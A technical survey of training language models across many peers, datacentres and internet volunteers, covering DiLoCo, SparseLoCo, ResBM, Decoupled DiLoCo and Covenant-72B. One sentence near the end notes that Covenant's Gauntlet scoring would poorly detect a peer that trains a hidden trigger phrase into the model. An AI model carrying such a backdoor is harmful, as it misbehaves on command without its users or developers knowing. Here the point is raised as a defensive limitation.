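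The last column converts loss to computing power. With eight peers, the 180-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.019. By interpolation between the data-parallel results, ordinary training would reach that loss with a model of about 144 million parameters. Under Chinchilla scaling, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so the eight peers used about one and a half times as much compute as ordinary training would need for the same loss.

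Going from one peer to eight takes three doublings, and going from one to 10,000 takes a little over 13. If every doubling multiplied the compute needed by the same factor, a pool that needs 1.5 times as much compute at eight peers would need about six times as much at 10,000, and would do the useful work of fewer than 1,700 peers. The same calculation from the 2.4-billion-parameter result gives 2.8 times as much.

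Neither figure is very reliable, because both extrapolate from three doublings to 13. The loss in the table also rises more with each doubling. For the largest model, it rose by 0.009 between two and four peers and by 0.019 between four and eight, so a constant factor is probably optimistic. However, the penalty shrinks steadily as models grow. Charles and colleagues predicted that two peers would do slightly better than data parallelism above a few billion parameters, and their runs at 4 and 10 billion parameters matched that prediction.

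Part of DiLoCo's advantage at small peer counts comes from its outer step, not from pooling. A single peer that applied the outer step to its own work did better than ordinary training at every model size, with a loss of 2.317 for the largest model. Compared with that single peer, splitting the 2.4-billion-parameter run among eight peers takes about 1.4 times the compute.

### Sending less in each exchange

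Streaming DiLoCo, the overlapping method that Douillard and colleagues tested, applies the outer step to one fragment of the model at a time. Each peer then takes a weighted average of the updated fragment and its own newer copy. The method spreads the traffic over time but doesn't reduce the total.

SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues developed, shrinks the message itself. Each peer sends only its largest changes, rounds them heavily, and saves the rest for later rounds. If *e* is what the peer held back before and Δ is its new change, each round works as follows:

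*a* = β × *e* + Δ

message = *Q*(Top-*k*(*a*))

new *e* = *a* − message

new θ = θ − α × (average of all peers' messages)

Top-*k* keeps the *k* values with the largest magnitudes in each block of 4,096 parameters and drops the others. *Q* rounds each kept value to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. The outer step size is α, and β, set to 0.95, makes old leftovers fade slowly. Saving the leftovers is called error feedback.

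A peer eventually sends a moderate change if it keeps pointing the same way. In a block of four parameters where the peer may send one value, ignoring rounding, suppose the first round's changes are 0.9, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.2. The peer sends 0.9 and holds back the other three. If the second round's changes are the same, the totals become 0.9, 0.195, −0.975 and 0.39, and the peer sends −0.975.

Earlier attempts to combine DiLoCo with Top-*k* performed poorly. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the outer momentum repeated the few large changes in later rounds, where they outweighed all the others. SparseLoCo drops the outer momentum because the leftovers do a similar job, accumulating each peer's consistent changes over many rounds.

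In the main test, eight peers trained a 512-million-parameter model with 15 inner steps. SparseLoCo sent 3.12% of the values and reached a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.69 for ordinary data parallelism and 2.76 for DiLoCo. At the median home upload speed of 57 Mbps, SparseLoCo's 17-megabyte message would take 2.4 seconds to send, and DiLoCo's 512-megabyte message would take 72 seconds. Across the whole run, each SparseLoCo peer produced about 900 times less data than a peer that sent a 16-bit gradient at every step. Rounding the values to 2 bits did not measurably increase the loss, but rounding them to 1 bit raised it to 4.79.

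The positions of the values sent take up most of each message. Even with a compact code, a position takes 6.6 bits, three times as many as the value itself.

Downloads are a bigger problem for a large pool. Peers choose different positions, so their messages are hard to combine by passing them round a ring, and in the simplest arrangement every peer downloads every other peer's message. With 1,000 peers, each would download 17 gigabytes per round, which would take 21 minutes at the median home speed of 107 Mbps. A server that added up the messages first could limit each download to about the size of the model. Uploads stay small in either case, which suits home connections.

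The savings from exchanging less often and from sending fewer values also don't multiply as freely as the bandwidth formula suggests. With eight peers, the best result came from sending 3.12% of the values at 15 inner steps, but 25% at 100 inner steps. Exchanges were then 6.7 times less frequent, but each carried eight times as many values, so the number sent per training step barely changed. The loss was also worse, at 2.82.

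Adding peers also remained a problem. With 50 inner steps and 32 peers, SparseLoCo's best loss was 2.88, compared with 2.93 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for ordinary training.

Sarfi and colleagues also combined SparseLoCo with streaming in a billion-parameter model, which they split into three fragments. The largest burst of data fell from 35 megabytes to 12 with no change in the loss. SparseLoCo has since been used outside the laboratory, in *Covenant-72B*.

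### Routing around slow or missing peers

Unlike DiLoCo, pipeline parallelism stalls every other peer if one drops out, because the layers it held are lost. SWARM, built by Ryabinin and colleagues, avoids this by giving each group of layers to several interchangeable peers.

When a peer finishes its part of the work on a piece of text, it sends the activations to one of the peers that hold the next layers, so the peers don't form a fixed chain. It favours peers that have been responding faster. If one takes a second per piece and another takes three, the first gets about three-quarters of the work. If the chosen peer doesn't reply, the sender tries another with the same layers. The system also periodically compares the queues at each stage, and a peer from a stage with little work downloads the layers of an overloaded stage and joins it.

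Ryabinin and colleagues tested SWARM on spot machines with T4 chips, an older and modest NVIDIA design, over a network slower than 200 Mbps. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters that reused the same parameters in several layers, so it needed about as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model. Reusing parameters reduced the memory each peer needed and the amount of data to average. SWARM solves the problem of unreliable peers but does not itself shrink the activations, so the T4 run needed separate compression to fit its network.

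### Squeezing activations through a narrow layer

Activations are harder to compress than updates because an error in them passes straight into the next layer, and each further boundary between peers adds more error. An error in one peer's update gets averaged with the other peers' updates, and error feedback can correct it later. Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this in *ResBM* by making the compression part of the model, so that training adjusts the rest of the model to it.

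At each boundary, the sending peer runs an extra layer that turns the 4,096 activations for each token into 32 numbers. The receiving peer runs another that expands them back to 4,096. Training adjusts both layers along with the rest of the model. The two layers add 3.3% to the model's parameters and cut the traffic 128-fold.

Earlier narrow layers damaged training because they blocked a shortcut that language models depend on. Each layer normally adds its result to its input and passes on the sum, so information can travel through the whole model with little change, and gradients can travel back the same way. ResBM keeps a narrow version of this shortcut. The first 32 numbers skip the compression layers and cross the boundary directly, and the receiver fills the remaining positions with zeros.

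Aboudib and colleagues split a 2-billion-parameter model across eight A10G chips, with one block of layers on each, and trained it for 12 hours under several conditions. The ResBM figures below come from runs with Muon, the better of two optimizers.

| Condition | Link | Tokens per second | Loss after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 10 Gbps | 7,530 | 3.86 |
| Ordinary model | 80 Mbps | 609 | 5.28 |
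| ResBM, 128-fold compression | 80 Mbps | 6,795 | 3.98 |

ResBM recovered 90% of the speed on links 125 times slower, without using their full capacity. At the message sizes Aboudib and colleagues report, each link carried an average of about 3.5 Mbps in each direction, less than a fifth of what a typical T-Mobile home wireless customer can upload. With messages that small, latency is likely to limit a chain of real homes more than bandwidth does.

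The evidence on quality is weaker. Twelve hours of training covers about 300 million tokens, too few to show much about the finished model. In a longer run of 26 billion tokens, ResBM reached a perplexity of 21.77 and the ordinary model 21.75, but this run used a single chip, so it involved no network. ResBM also trained with Muon, while the ordinary model used an older formula, AdamW, which Aboudib and colleagues chose because earlier work on compression had used it. They found that ordinary models also learn faster with Muon, so the better formula accounts for part of ResBM's near-equal score.

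### The 2026 tests at low bandwidth

Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues designed Factored Gossip DiLoCo for single graphics cards on connections of 50 Mbps to 1 Gbps. Each peer starts a new round immediately from its own copy of the model, and the peers average the whole group's parameters in the background while they train. Each peer then applies its latest change to that average. In an optional second exchange, random pairs of peers average their latest changes, which keeps the copies closer together but makes the chips wait.

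After 30 billion tokens of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 15.91 with the background exchange alone, 15.60 with both exchanges, 15.52 with DiLoCo and 14.85 with ordinary training. In simulation at 200 Mbps, the chips spent 100% of the time computing with the background exchange alone, 66% with both exchanges, 53% with DiLoCo and 1% with ordinary training. The simulated training time for 1 trillion tokens was 16 weeks with the background exchange alone and 29 weeks with DiLoCo.

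The background exchange has to finish before the inner steps do. It takes as long as about 90 inner steps at 200 Mbps and 180 at 100 Mbps, and would take about 315 at the median home upload speed. Quality had already fallen sharply by 500 inner steps.

In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), no exchange involves every peer. After each training step, each peer sends about 3% of its parameter values to a few others, and these partners change every time. The peers' copies of the model are never identical, so adding the same change to each would give different results. Peers therefore send the new values instead of the changes. With eight peers and 551 million parameters, the loss was 2.65, against 2.63 for ordinary data parallelism. With 134 million parameters, it rose only from 3.19 at eight peers to 3.23 at 128.

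This is the best result so far on adding peers, but it requires a lot of communication. Each of the 128 peers sent its selection to 64 others, so the values sent at every step added up to twice the whole model. The speed tests used eight graphics cards in one machine, with links capped at 1 to 10 Gbps and no added latency. At the median home upload speed, even the eight-peer version of the larger model would need at least half a minute of uploading per step.

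When Cagnasso and colleagues slowed some links to 100 Mbps for five minutes, SPICE kept about two-thirds of its speed, or 86% when peers stopped waiting for late messages, while ordinary training almost stopped.

*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPES, a method for training mixture-of-experts models with less memory. Each peer stores the whole model but trains only its own share of the experts and the parts that every token uses, so it needs gradients and running averages only for what it trains. For a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 peers, memory fell from 55 gigabytes per peer to 35, which is still more than gaming cards have.

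Each expert then learns only from its own peer's text, so SPES blends similar experts early in training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 51.0% on eight multiple-choice tests, compared with 50.0% for centralised training and 49.8% for DiLoCo. Without the blending, it scored 49.0%. The larger runs used Ethernet at 13 and 17 Gbps, more than 200 times the median home upload speed, although the abstract describes the links as internet connections. In the 7-billion-parameter run, each peer uploaded 9.8 gigabytes per round, which would take 23 minutes at the median home upload speed.

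Long texts create another kind of traffic. A language model relates each token to all the earlier ones, and a text of 132,000 tokens takes so much memory that developers split it among chips, which must then exchange data at every layer. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) cut this exchange by 96.5%. They found that the data varies mostly along a few directions, so peers can send coordinates along those directions and rebuild the rest. On eight A100 chips connected at 300 Mbps, an 800-million-parameter model processed 55,000 tokens a second with this compression and 2,700 without it. The uncompressed model needed a 100 Gbps network to reach 56,000. Final perplexity was 17.06 with compression and 17.18 without it on the 100 Gbps network. AT&T Fiber's median upload speed of 321 Mbps would just be enough,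 but most home lines would fall well short.

The last test concerns fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular task. In *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) arranged 64 A100 chips as eight pipelines of eight and limited every link to 200 Mbps. Seven pipelines discarded 95% of their activations at random. Sender and receiver generated the same random pattern, so they didn't have to transmit the positions of the remaining activations. The eighth pipeline sent complete activations and so ran slowly. The others used its gradients, which arrived 20 to 25 steps late, to filter noise out of their own.

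The filter was essential. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B solved 17.7% of programming problems after ordinary fine-tuning, 7.2% with the random discarding alone and 20.7% with the filter added. On school mathematics problems, it solved 34.1% with the filter and 37.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The table puts these tests side by side, with perplexities converted to losses. Where a source gives no loss, it lists a test score.

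| Method | Parameters | Peers | Links | Quality with the method | Quality with full communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseLoCo | 512 million | 8 | Throttled to 300 Mbps | Loss 2.70 | Loss 2.69 |
| ResBM, 12-hour run | 2 billion | 8 | Limited to 80 Mbps | Loss 3.98 | Loss 3.86 |
| Factored Gossip DiLoCo, both exchanges | 1.5 billion | 8 | 100 and 200 Mbps, simulated | Loss 2.75 | Loss 2.70 |
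| SPICE | 551 million | 8 | Throttled to 1–10 Gbps | Loss 2.65 | Loss 2.63 |
| SPES | 1 billion | Not comparable (2B run: 16) | 13–17 Gbps Ethernet in the larger runs | Test average 51.0% | Test average 50.0% |
| Mixtures of subspaces | 800 million | 8 | 300 Mbps | Loss 2.84 | Loss 2.84 |
| Fine-tuning over a GPU mesh | 1.2 billion | 64 | Throttled to 200 Mbps | Programming 20.7%, mathematics 34.1% | Programming 17.7%, mathematics 37.8% |

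None of these tests ran over real home connections. They used datacentre or workstation chips, and the researchers slowed the links or simulated slow ones, except in SPES, which used ordinary Ethernet.

### Objections and replies

Throttling links is reasonable in a controlled experiment because both runs use the same chips and text, so a difference in loss comes from the method. In a run across real homes, failures and uneven hardware would also affect the loss. But a bandwidth cap leaves out the long delays, slow uploads and switched-off computers of a real home pool. Several of the caps are also generous, and of the tests in the table, only ResBM ran a model on links close to the median home upload speed.

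The small size of the models is a more serious objection. DeepSeek-V3 is more than 300 times as large as the biggest model in the table. Charles and colleagues found that the penalty for eight peers fell from 3.9% of the loss at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion, and by the square-cube law, pipeline parallelism should also get easier with size. However, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found that larger models tolerated long intervals less well. Going from 100 to 1,000 inner steps hardly affected a 160-million-parameter model but clearly harmed models of 600 million and 1.5 billion. The two findings are compatible, since Charles and colleagues used only 30 inner steps, but home connections need the longer intervals. *Covenant-72B* shows that a much larger model can train this way, but Sarfi and colleagues concede that a matching centralised run was too expensive, so nobody knows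 how much quality was lost.

Eight datacentres of 100,000 chips each would pool 800,000 chips with no more copies of the model than these experiments had. Pipelines would partly solve the problem for homes by spreading each copy across several of them. Ten thousand homes in chains of eight would hold 1,250 copies instead of 10,000, and the sixfold penalty extrapolated from Charles and colleagues' results would fall to about fourfold. Chains of 100 would reduce it to about two and a half, but the homes would spend much more time waiting for messages to travel along the chain.

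That answer requires compressing both the activations and the updates, and the fine-tuning test on 64 chips is one of the few experiments that have done so. Compressing only the activations made training 1.4 times as fast, and compressing only the updates made it 3.3 times as fast, because the uncompressed traffic still limited the speed. Compressing both, with the filter, made it about 42 times as fast. Ramasinghe and colleagues do not expect their filter to work in pretraining, where the useful directions for the updates change too quickly for late gradients to be a good guide.

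## Training one model across several datacentres

Training one model across several of a company's own datacentres is easier than training it across a pool of homes. Each site has a lot of compute and fast internal links, the model needs only a few copies, and the company can buy more bandwidth between sites. The amount it has to buy depends mainly on how often the sites synchronise.

### What companies have done

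Google has split training between sites since its first Gemini models. According to *multicluster training*, a collection of notes on the technique, Google gave each block of 4,096 chips its own copy of the model and used data parallelism between blocks, some of them at different sites. OpenAI confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four buildings close together. That would fit the locations given by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks datacentres, which places Google's main groups of AI sites in two regions, Ohio and Iowa/Nebraska. A signal crosses 50 kilometres of fibre in a quarter of a millisecond, so latency hardly matters at that distance.

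Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks*, write that Google spreads AI work over several campuses because electricity is harder to move than data. Traffic on its long-distance network grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025. Google Cloud also advertises a million-chip cluster that would span several sites. Both sources describe capacity, and neither names a model that Google trained across several campuses.

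The best-documented long-distance run is NVIDIA's. It trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn. The split run was over 96% as fast as the Chicago run, with FLOP utilisation falling from 51% to 49%.

NVIDIA achieved this by exchanging gradients in three stages. First, the chips at each site add up their gradients, so that each chip holds the site's total for one slice of the parameters. Each chip then combines its slice with the matching slice from the other city. Finally, the chips at each site share the finished slices. Only the middle stage uses the long link, which carries one copy of the gradient each way regardless of the number of chips. Each copy is 5.4 terabits at 16 bits per parameter. The software also splits the exchange into chunks and sends them while the chips compute, which keeps most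 of the 21-millisecond delay from slowing training.

If, for illustration, a step took ten seconds and the exchange could use all ten, 540 Gbps would be enough. But 3,072 chips is a small cluster by current standards. With a hundred times as many chips and the same batch size, each step would take a hundredth of the time and the link would need a hundred times the bandwidth.

Microsoft has built its network for that larger scale. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fibre network between the company's Fairwater sites, which are about 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft deployed 120,000 miles of fibre for it, some of it new and some bought years before. The Atlanta site opened in October 2025 and the Wisconsin site officially opened in June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026). Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's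 cloud business, told Patel in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* that neighbouring Fairwater buildings in Atlanta would share a one-petabit network and that the long-distance network would continue to Wisconsin.

In 2025 Guthrie said the long-distance network could carry up to 400 Tbps. If two sites had all of that capacity between them, they could keep a model of about six trillion parameters, nine times the size of DeepSeek-V3, fully synchronised with each exchange taking a quarter of a second. Microsoft's accounts include no speed or test scores for a model trained at both sites, so NVIDIA's much smaller run is better evidence on efficiency.

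Smaller companies are starting to do the same over shorter distances. DriveNets' *Scale-across AI*, a seller's account of its own equipment, describes how the cloud company WhiteFiber joined two datacentres 83 kilometres apart into one cluster.

### A ten-gigawatt run with full synchronisation

Epoch AI sketched a design for training one model across 23 datacentres that synchronise at every step. The datacentres would sit beside gas power stations in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect them. Together they would have 10 gigawatts of power, enough to run about 51,000 GB200 racks. In 100 days, the racks would train a model that has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them for each token.

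With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the sites have about 4.8 seconds for each step. Epoch AI allows the exchange to add 5% to that, or roughly 250 milliseconds. The time divides up as follows:

- **Sending the data.** Half of the gradient travels clockwise round the ring and half anticlockwise, so each link carries about one 16-bit number per parameter in each direction. For 72 trillion parameters that is 1.15 petabits, which takes 190 milliseconds at 6 Pbps.
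- **Distance.** Light in fibre needs 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 24 milliseconds for the whole ring.
- **Switches.** Each site adds 28 microseconds, and all 23 together add less than a millisecond.

The total is about 215 milliseconds, or 4.5% of a step. In the worst case, the run would take four or five extra days. The delay would be shorter if the sites began exchanging gradients before they finished computing.

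The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of building the datacentres. The cable would cost about $290 million and the switches another $120 million. Burying the cable accounts for most of the total, at $53,000 per kilometre, while the 120 pairs of fibre inside it add only $6,700 per kilometre.

That percentage is probably too low, because Epoch AI's listed costs do not include transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Every 800 Gbps channel needs one at each end, or about 345,000 for the whole ring. At an assumed $5,000 each, they would cost $1.7 billion and bring the network to a little over 2% of the construction cost, which is still a small price for access to ten gigawatts of power.

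The batch size matters more than the cost of fibre. Schaipp's law implies 1.3-second steps for a run with this much text, so a 215-millisecond exchange would add about 17% to the training time. Cutting the increase back to 5% would take about 28 Pbps on each link. The smallest site, in Illinois, has ports for only 44 Pbps, so it could not supply two such links.

Existing links are therefore not enough for this method at this scale. Six petabits per second is 15 times what Microsoft advertised for its entire long-distance AI network in 2025.

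### Letting each site train at its own pace

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which Google published in April 2026, describes a method that avoids most of that traffic. As in DiLoCo, groups of chips called learners each train on their own text between exchanges, but here they never stop to wait for one another.

The model is split into 24 fragments. At every step, each learner sends one fragment to a program called the syncer and receives an updated version of one it sent earlier, so a full exchange takes 24 steps. The syncer averages the learners' versions of each fragment and applies the outer step. It runs on ordinary server processors because this work needs little arithmetic.

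The syncer can proceed as soon as one learner has reported, though it normally waits up to a step for more. It weights each learner by the number of tokens processed since the last update, multiplied by the tokens per step. Suppose learner A takes 24 steps of 1 million tokens each. Learner B has slower chips and takes 12 such steps. Learner C has lost half of its chips, so it takes 24 steps of half a million tokens. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. C gets half of B's weight, although both processed the same amount of text, because C's smaller batches gave noisier gradients.

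Plain averaging shrinks the update when there are many learners, because their changes point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel. The average of eight changes is only about a third as long as each one. Google therefore averages the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5.

A learner that returns after a long failure copies the parameters and running averages from a healthy learner. It stores the updates that arrive during copying and applies them afterwards. The rest of the system continues to train during this recovery.

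### Which results are real

Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's public announcement, presents measured results alongside simulated ones. They support different conclusions.

| Result | Decoupled DiLoCo | Ordinary data parallelism | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 12 billion parameters over 2–5 Gbps | About the same as with all chips in one place | More than 20 times slower | Real run, four US regions |
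| Bandwidth for 5 billion parameters at 8 sites | 0.84 Gbps | 198 Gbps | Simulation |
| Share of time spent on useful work, 1.2 million chips | 88% | 27% | Simulation |
| Average score on text and image tests | 64.1% | 64.4% | Real training |

The 12-billion-parameter run had eight learners: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. It used existing bandwidth between Google's sites, which is the strongest evidence that a company can train across distant sites without laying new cable. The factor of 20 is less impressive, because Google's paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning a large run with ordinary data parallelism would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

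The bandwidth simulation assumes one-second steps, chips that compute 95% of the time, and 4-bit numbers. Spreading a full exchange over 24 steps cuts the traffic 24-fold, and sending 4 bits instead of 16 cuts it by a further factor of four. The rest of the 236-fold saving comes from giving each exchange longer to finish. With five-second steps, the bandwidth requirements fall to 0.17 Gbps and 40 Gbps.

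In the failure simulation, the 27% figure is for a weak baseline, a system that stops completely whenever any chip breaks. A system that drops the broken part and continues would spend 58% of its time on useful work, and Google's paper uses this as the main comparison.

Google also assumed one failure per chip per year. The interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run work out to one per chip every 5.8 years. At Meta's rate, interpolating between Google's results gives about 85% for the system that drops broken parts and 97% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners. Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage is therefore much smaller than at Google's assumed rate, unless newer chips fail more often than Meta's did.

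### Quality and mixed chips

Models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored about as well on standard tests as models trained normally. A 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0% on text tests, compared with 67.8% for normal training, and 55.3% on image tests, compared with 56.2%. The largest gap was on image tests with a 5-billion-parameter model, which scored 47.2% compared with 49.3% after 72 billion tokens. The gap disappeared when Google trained a model of that size on a trillion tokens.

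Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, since the scores for ordinary training varied by that much between runs. Test scores are also less sensitive than loss, which was slightly but consistently worse with eight peers in the experiments by Charles and colleagues. After a short round of further training, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower than the ordinarily trained one on a test of knowledge (18.6% against 21.4%) but much higher on school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%). The published scores come from models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. For the 12-billion-parameter run across four regions, the paper reports only speed.

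Google also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of its chips at once, with four learners on TPU v6e and four on TPU v5p. The slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest, and Google added another 10% of artificial variation.

| Syncer's rule | Time spent on useful work | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| Proceed after the first | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
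| Proceed after the first, but allow a short wait | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

The syncer often merges only one learner's work at a time without the short wait. With it, training on mixed chips lost no time and almost no quality, so a company could add an older site with slower chips to a run.

Extra learners can also join and leave during training. Google started with four learners and added up to twelve more for parts of a run, to imitate sites with spare chips at night. With all twelve, training took 62% of the original time, while ordinary data parallelism with the same chips took 80%. The lowest possible figure was 50%, because the extra chips were available for only half of the computation.

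### From 5 billion parameters to trillions

Nobody has published a Decoupled DiLoCo run anywhere near the size of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, but a rough calculation can show how much bandwidth one would need. The table scales up Google's simulation with eight sites and five-second steps, close to the step time in Epoch AI's design. It assumes that traffic grows in proportion to the total number of parameters, and that a full exchange still takes 24 steps with 4-bit numbers. The last column scales Epoch AI's 6 Pbps in the same way.

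| Total parameters | Decoupled DiLoCo | Ordinary data parallelism, as Google simulated it | Full synchronisation within 5% of a step, as in Epoch AI's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.17 Gbps | 40 Gbps | 420 Gbps |
| 1 trillion | 34 Gbps | 8 Tbps | 83 Tbps |
| 10 trillion | 340 Gbps | 80 Tbps | 830 Tbps |
| 72 trillion | 2.4 Tbps | 580 Tbps | 6 Pbps |

The last two columns describe the same kind of training but differ by a factor of ten because they are based on different assumptions about how much the exchange overlaps with computation. At 16 bits per number, Google's figure allows 3.5 seconds of each five-second step for the exchange, mostly while the chips are computing. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second and counts all of it as lost time. A real system would probably fall between the two.

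Decoupled DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth than either. A model of 72 trillion parameters would need 2.4 Tbps, or three of the 64 optical channels of 800 Gbps that one pair of fibres carries. A company could lease that much capacity on existing cables. An ordinary 10 Gbps business connection would be enough for a model of about 290 billion parameters, if each site had enough chips to train it.

Restoring a failed site takes more bandwidth than keeping a running one up to date. The returning learner needs three numbers for every parameter, and Google requires the copy to finish within 24 steps so that the learner doesn't fall too far behind. For 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits per number, that is 3.5 petabits in two minutes, or 29 Tbps. This is 12 times the routine traffic, but it still fits on one pair of fibres.

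The least certain assumption is that the method would still produce a good model at this scale. A 72-trillion-parameter model is 8,000 times as large as the biggest one whose scores Google published. Google and Charles et al. both found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, which is encouraging. But a company would be risking a training run worth billions of dollars on that trend continuing.

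### Why companies still prefer one large site

Epoch AI expects companies to put everything on one campus if they can. Using several sites adds points of failure in the links between them and makes it more complicated to save the state of a run and schedule its work. Laying fibre across state lines requires many permits, and each site needs its own skilled workers. A single site is also safer if training methods change, because any method that works across distant sites also works inside one, but a future method that needs more communication might work only inside one.

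The main reason to use several sites is electricity. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, and electricity companies hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new datacentres if those datacentres reduced their use for 22 hours a year, but that capacity is scattered. Microsoft says it is building in both Wisconsin and Georgia because the availability of land and power made it necessary to spread the work.

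Single sites are still growing, however. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Wisconsin site has 446,000 H100-equivalents and uses 369 megawatts for computing equipment. It projects that the site will reach 4.5 million H100-equivalents and 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. The site would then have about half the computing power of Epoch AI's 23-site design.

The equipment for joining distant sites is also new. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reported in November 2026 that Cisco and Marvell were still developing routers, switching chips and optical links for this purpose.

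These links have other uses, even for companies that never pretrain a model across them. Microsoft also uses its network to move fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training data generation to whichever site has free chips. Epoch AI expects generating rollouts and training data to take up much of the computing power in a ten-gigawatt cluster.

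## Models trained over the public internet

The organiser of a training run over the public internet has to work with the machines and connections that other people bring, unlike a company that links its own sites. Several groups have trained models this way since 2024, including one with 72 billion parameters. Most of the chips these groups used were in datacentres.

### The first runs

In 2021 volunteers helped researchers pretrain a small language model that performed about as well as models trained on hundreds of datacentre chips. Volunteers that year also trained an image generator similar to OpenAI's DALL-E as a demonstration for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, according to the project's website, *Training Transformers Together*.

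INTELLECT-1 (2024) trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with up to 14 peers, each running eight H100 chips. The peers used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps between exchanges and sent 8-bit numbers. According to *Covenant-72B*, each exchange took 8.3 minutes with 14 peers, while other accounts give seven minutes.

Prime Intellect, which organised the run, named Hugging Face, SemiAnalysis and others as contributors of compute. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that members of the public could take part only by renting datacentre H100s that the company had selected, at about $20 an hour, and not by lending their own chips.

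The table compares INTELLECT-1 with the main runs of 2026.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Peers at one time | Chips per peer | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 | 8 H100 | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 17 on average | At least 8 B200 | 94.5% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 100 | 1 graphics card with at least 24 GB | 54% |
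| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 | 1 A100 | 82% |

Pluralis measured its own FLOP. The other FLOP figures assume six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, seven times as much as for Covenant-72B. The last column shows how much of the time the GPUs were busy for Pluralis-8B, but for the other models it compares the length of the training phases with the pauses between them.

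The three 2026 runs were almost equally efficient, measured by the share of their chips' peak 16-bit FLOP that they used. Pluralis-8B used 24%, and Orion-100B used 25%, or 31% excluding pauses. Covenant-72B used about 23%, judging by its batch size and round length. The conventional run that Avraham and colleagues show as a benchmark on their public dashboard reached 40%.

### Covenant-72B and its untrusted peers

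Covenant AI published its results from training Covenant-72B in March 2026. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join the run without approval. Each peer held the whole model, took 30 inner steps in about 20 minutes, and then used SparseLoCo to compress its changes before sending them to the others. The run took 6,190 rounds, or about three months at 21 minutes each.

Each peer uploaded its message to storage rented from Cloudflare, and the others downloaded it from there rather than connecting to the peer directly. This avoids the problems home routers cause for incoming connections, because every connection goes out to a public server, but it also makes the pool depend on one company's datacentres.

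Covenant AI rewarded participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network. Payment attracts people who want the money without doing the work, for instance by uploading random numbers or copying another peer's message. A scoring system called Gauntlet guards against this:

1. Each peer receives its own portion of the training text, which may overlap with other peers' portions.
2. A validator, a program with access to the current model, checks all the uploads for simple faults, such as a peer that has lost step with the shared model.
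3. For some of the peers, the validator applies the upload to the model and measures how far the loss falls on a small sample of the text assigned to that peer.
4. The validator repeats the measurement on text from outside the peer's portion. If the loss falls further there, the peer gets a negative score.
5. The validator updates a long-running ranking of the peers and accepts at most 20 uploads for the round.

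The fourth step catches copying. An honest peer's upload might lower the loss by 0.004 on the peer's own pages and by 0.003 on other text. A copied upload has no such advantage on the copier's pages, because it comes from training on somebody else's. Gauntlet also rescales the accepted uploads relative to their median size, so one enormous upload cannot dominate the average. Gauntlet would be much weaker against a peer that trained the model to misbehave when given a rare phrase, since a small sample of text would hardly ever contain the phrase.

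An average of 24.4 peers submitted work in each round, and Gauntlet accepted 16.9. The organisers wanted a surplus so that a replacement was ready whenever someone left. The 94.5% utilisation by time does not account for the rejected work. If the rejected peers computed for as long as the others, only about 65% of the pool's time went into updates that were applied to the model.

Fewer peers took part than the schedule needed, so the organisers extended the run by holding the learning rate (the size of the inner steps) constant for 13,500 steps. When the loss later stopped improving, they cut the outer step size from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

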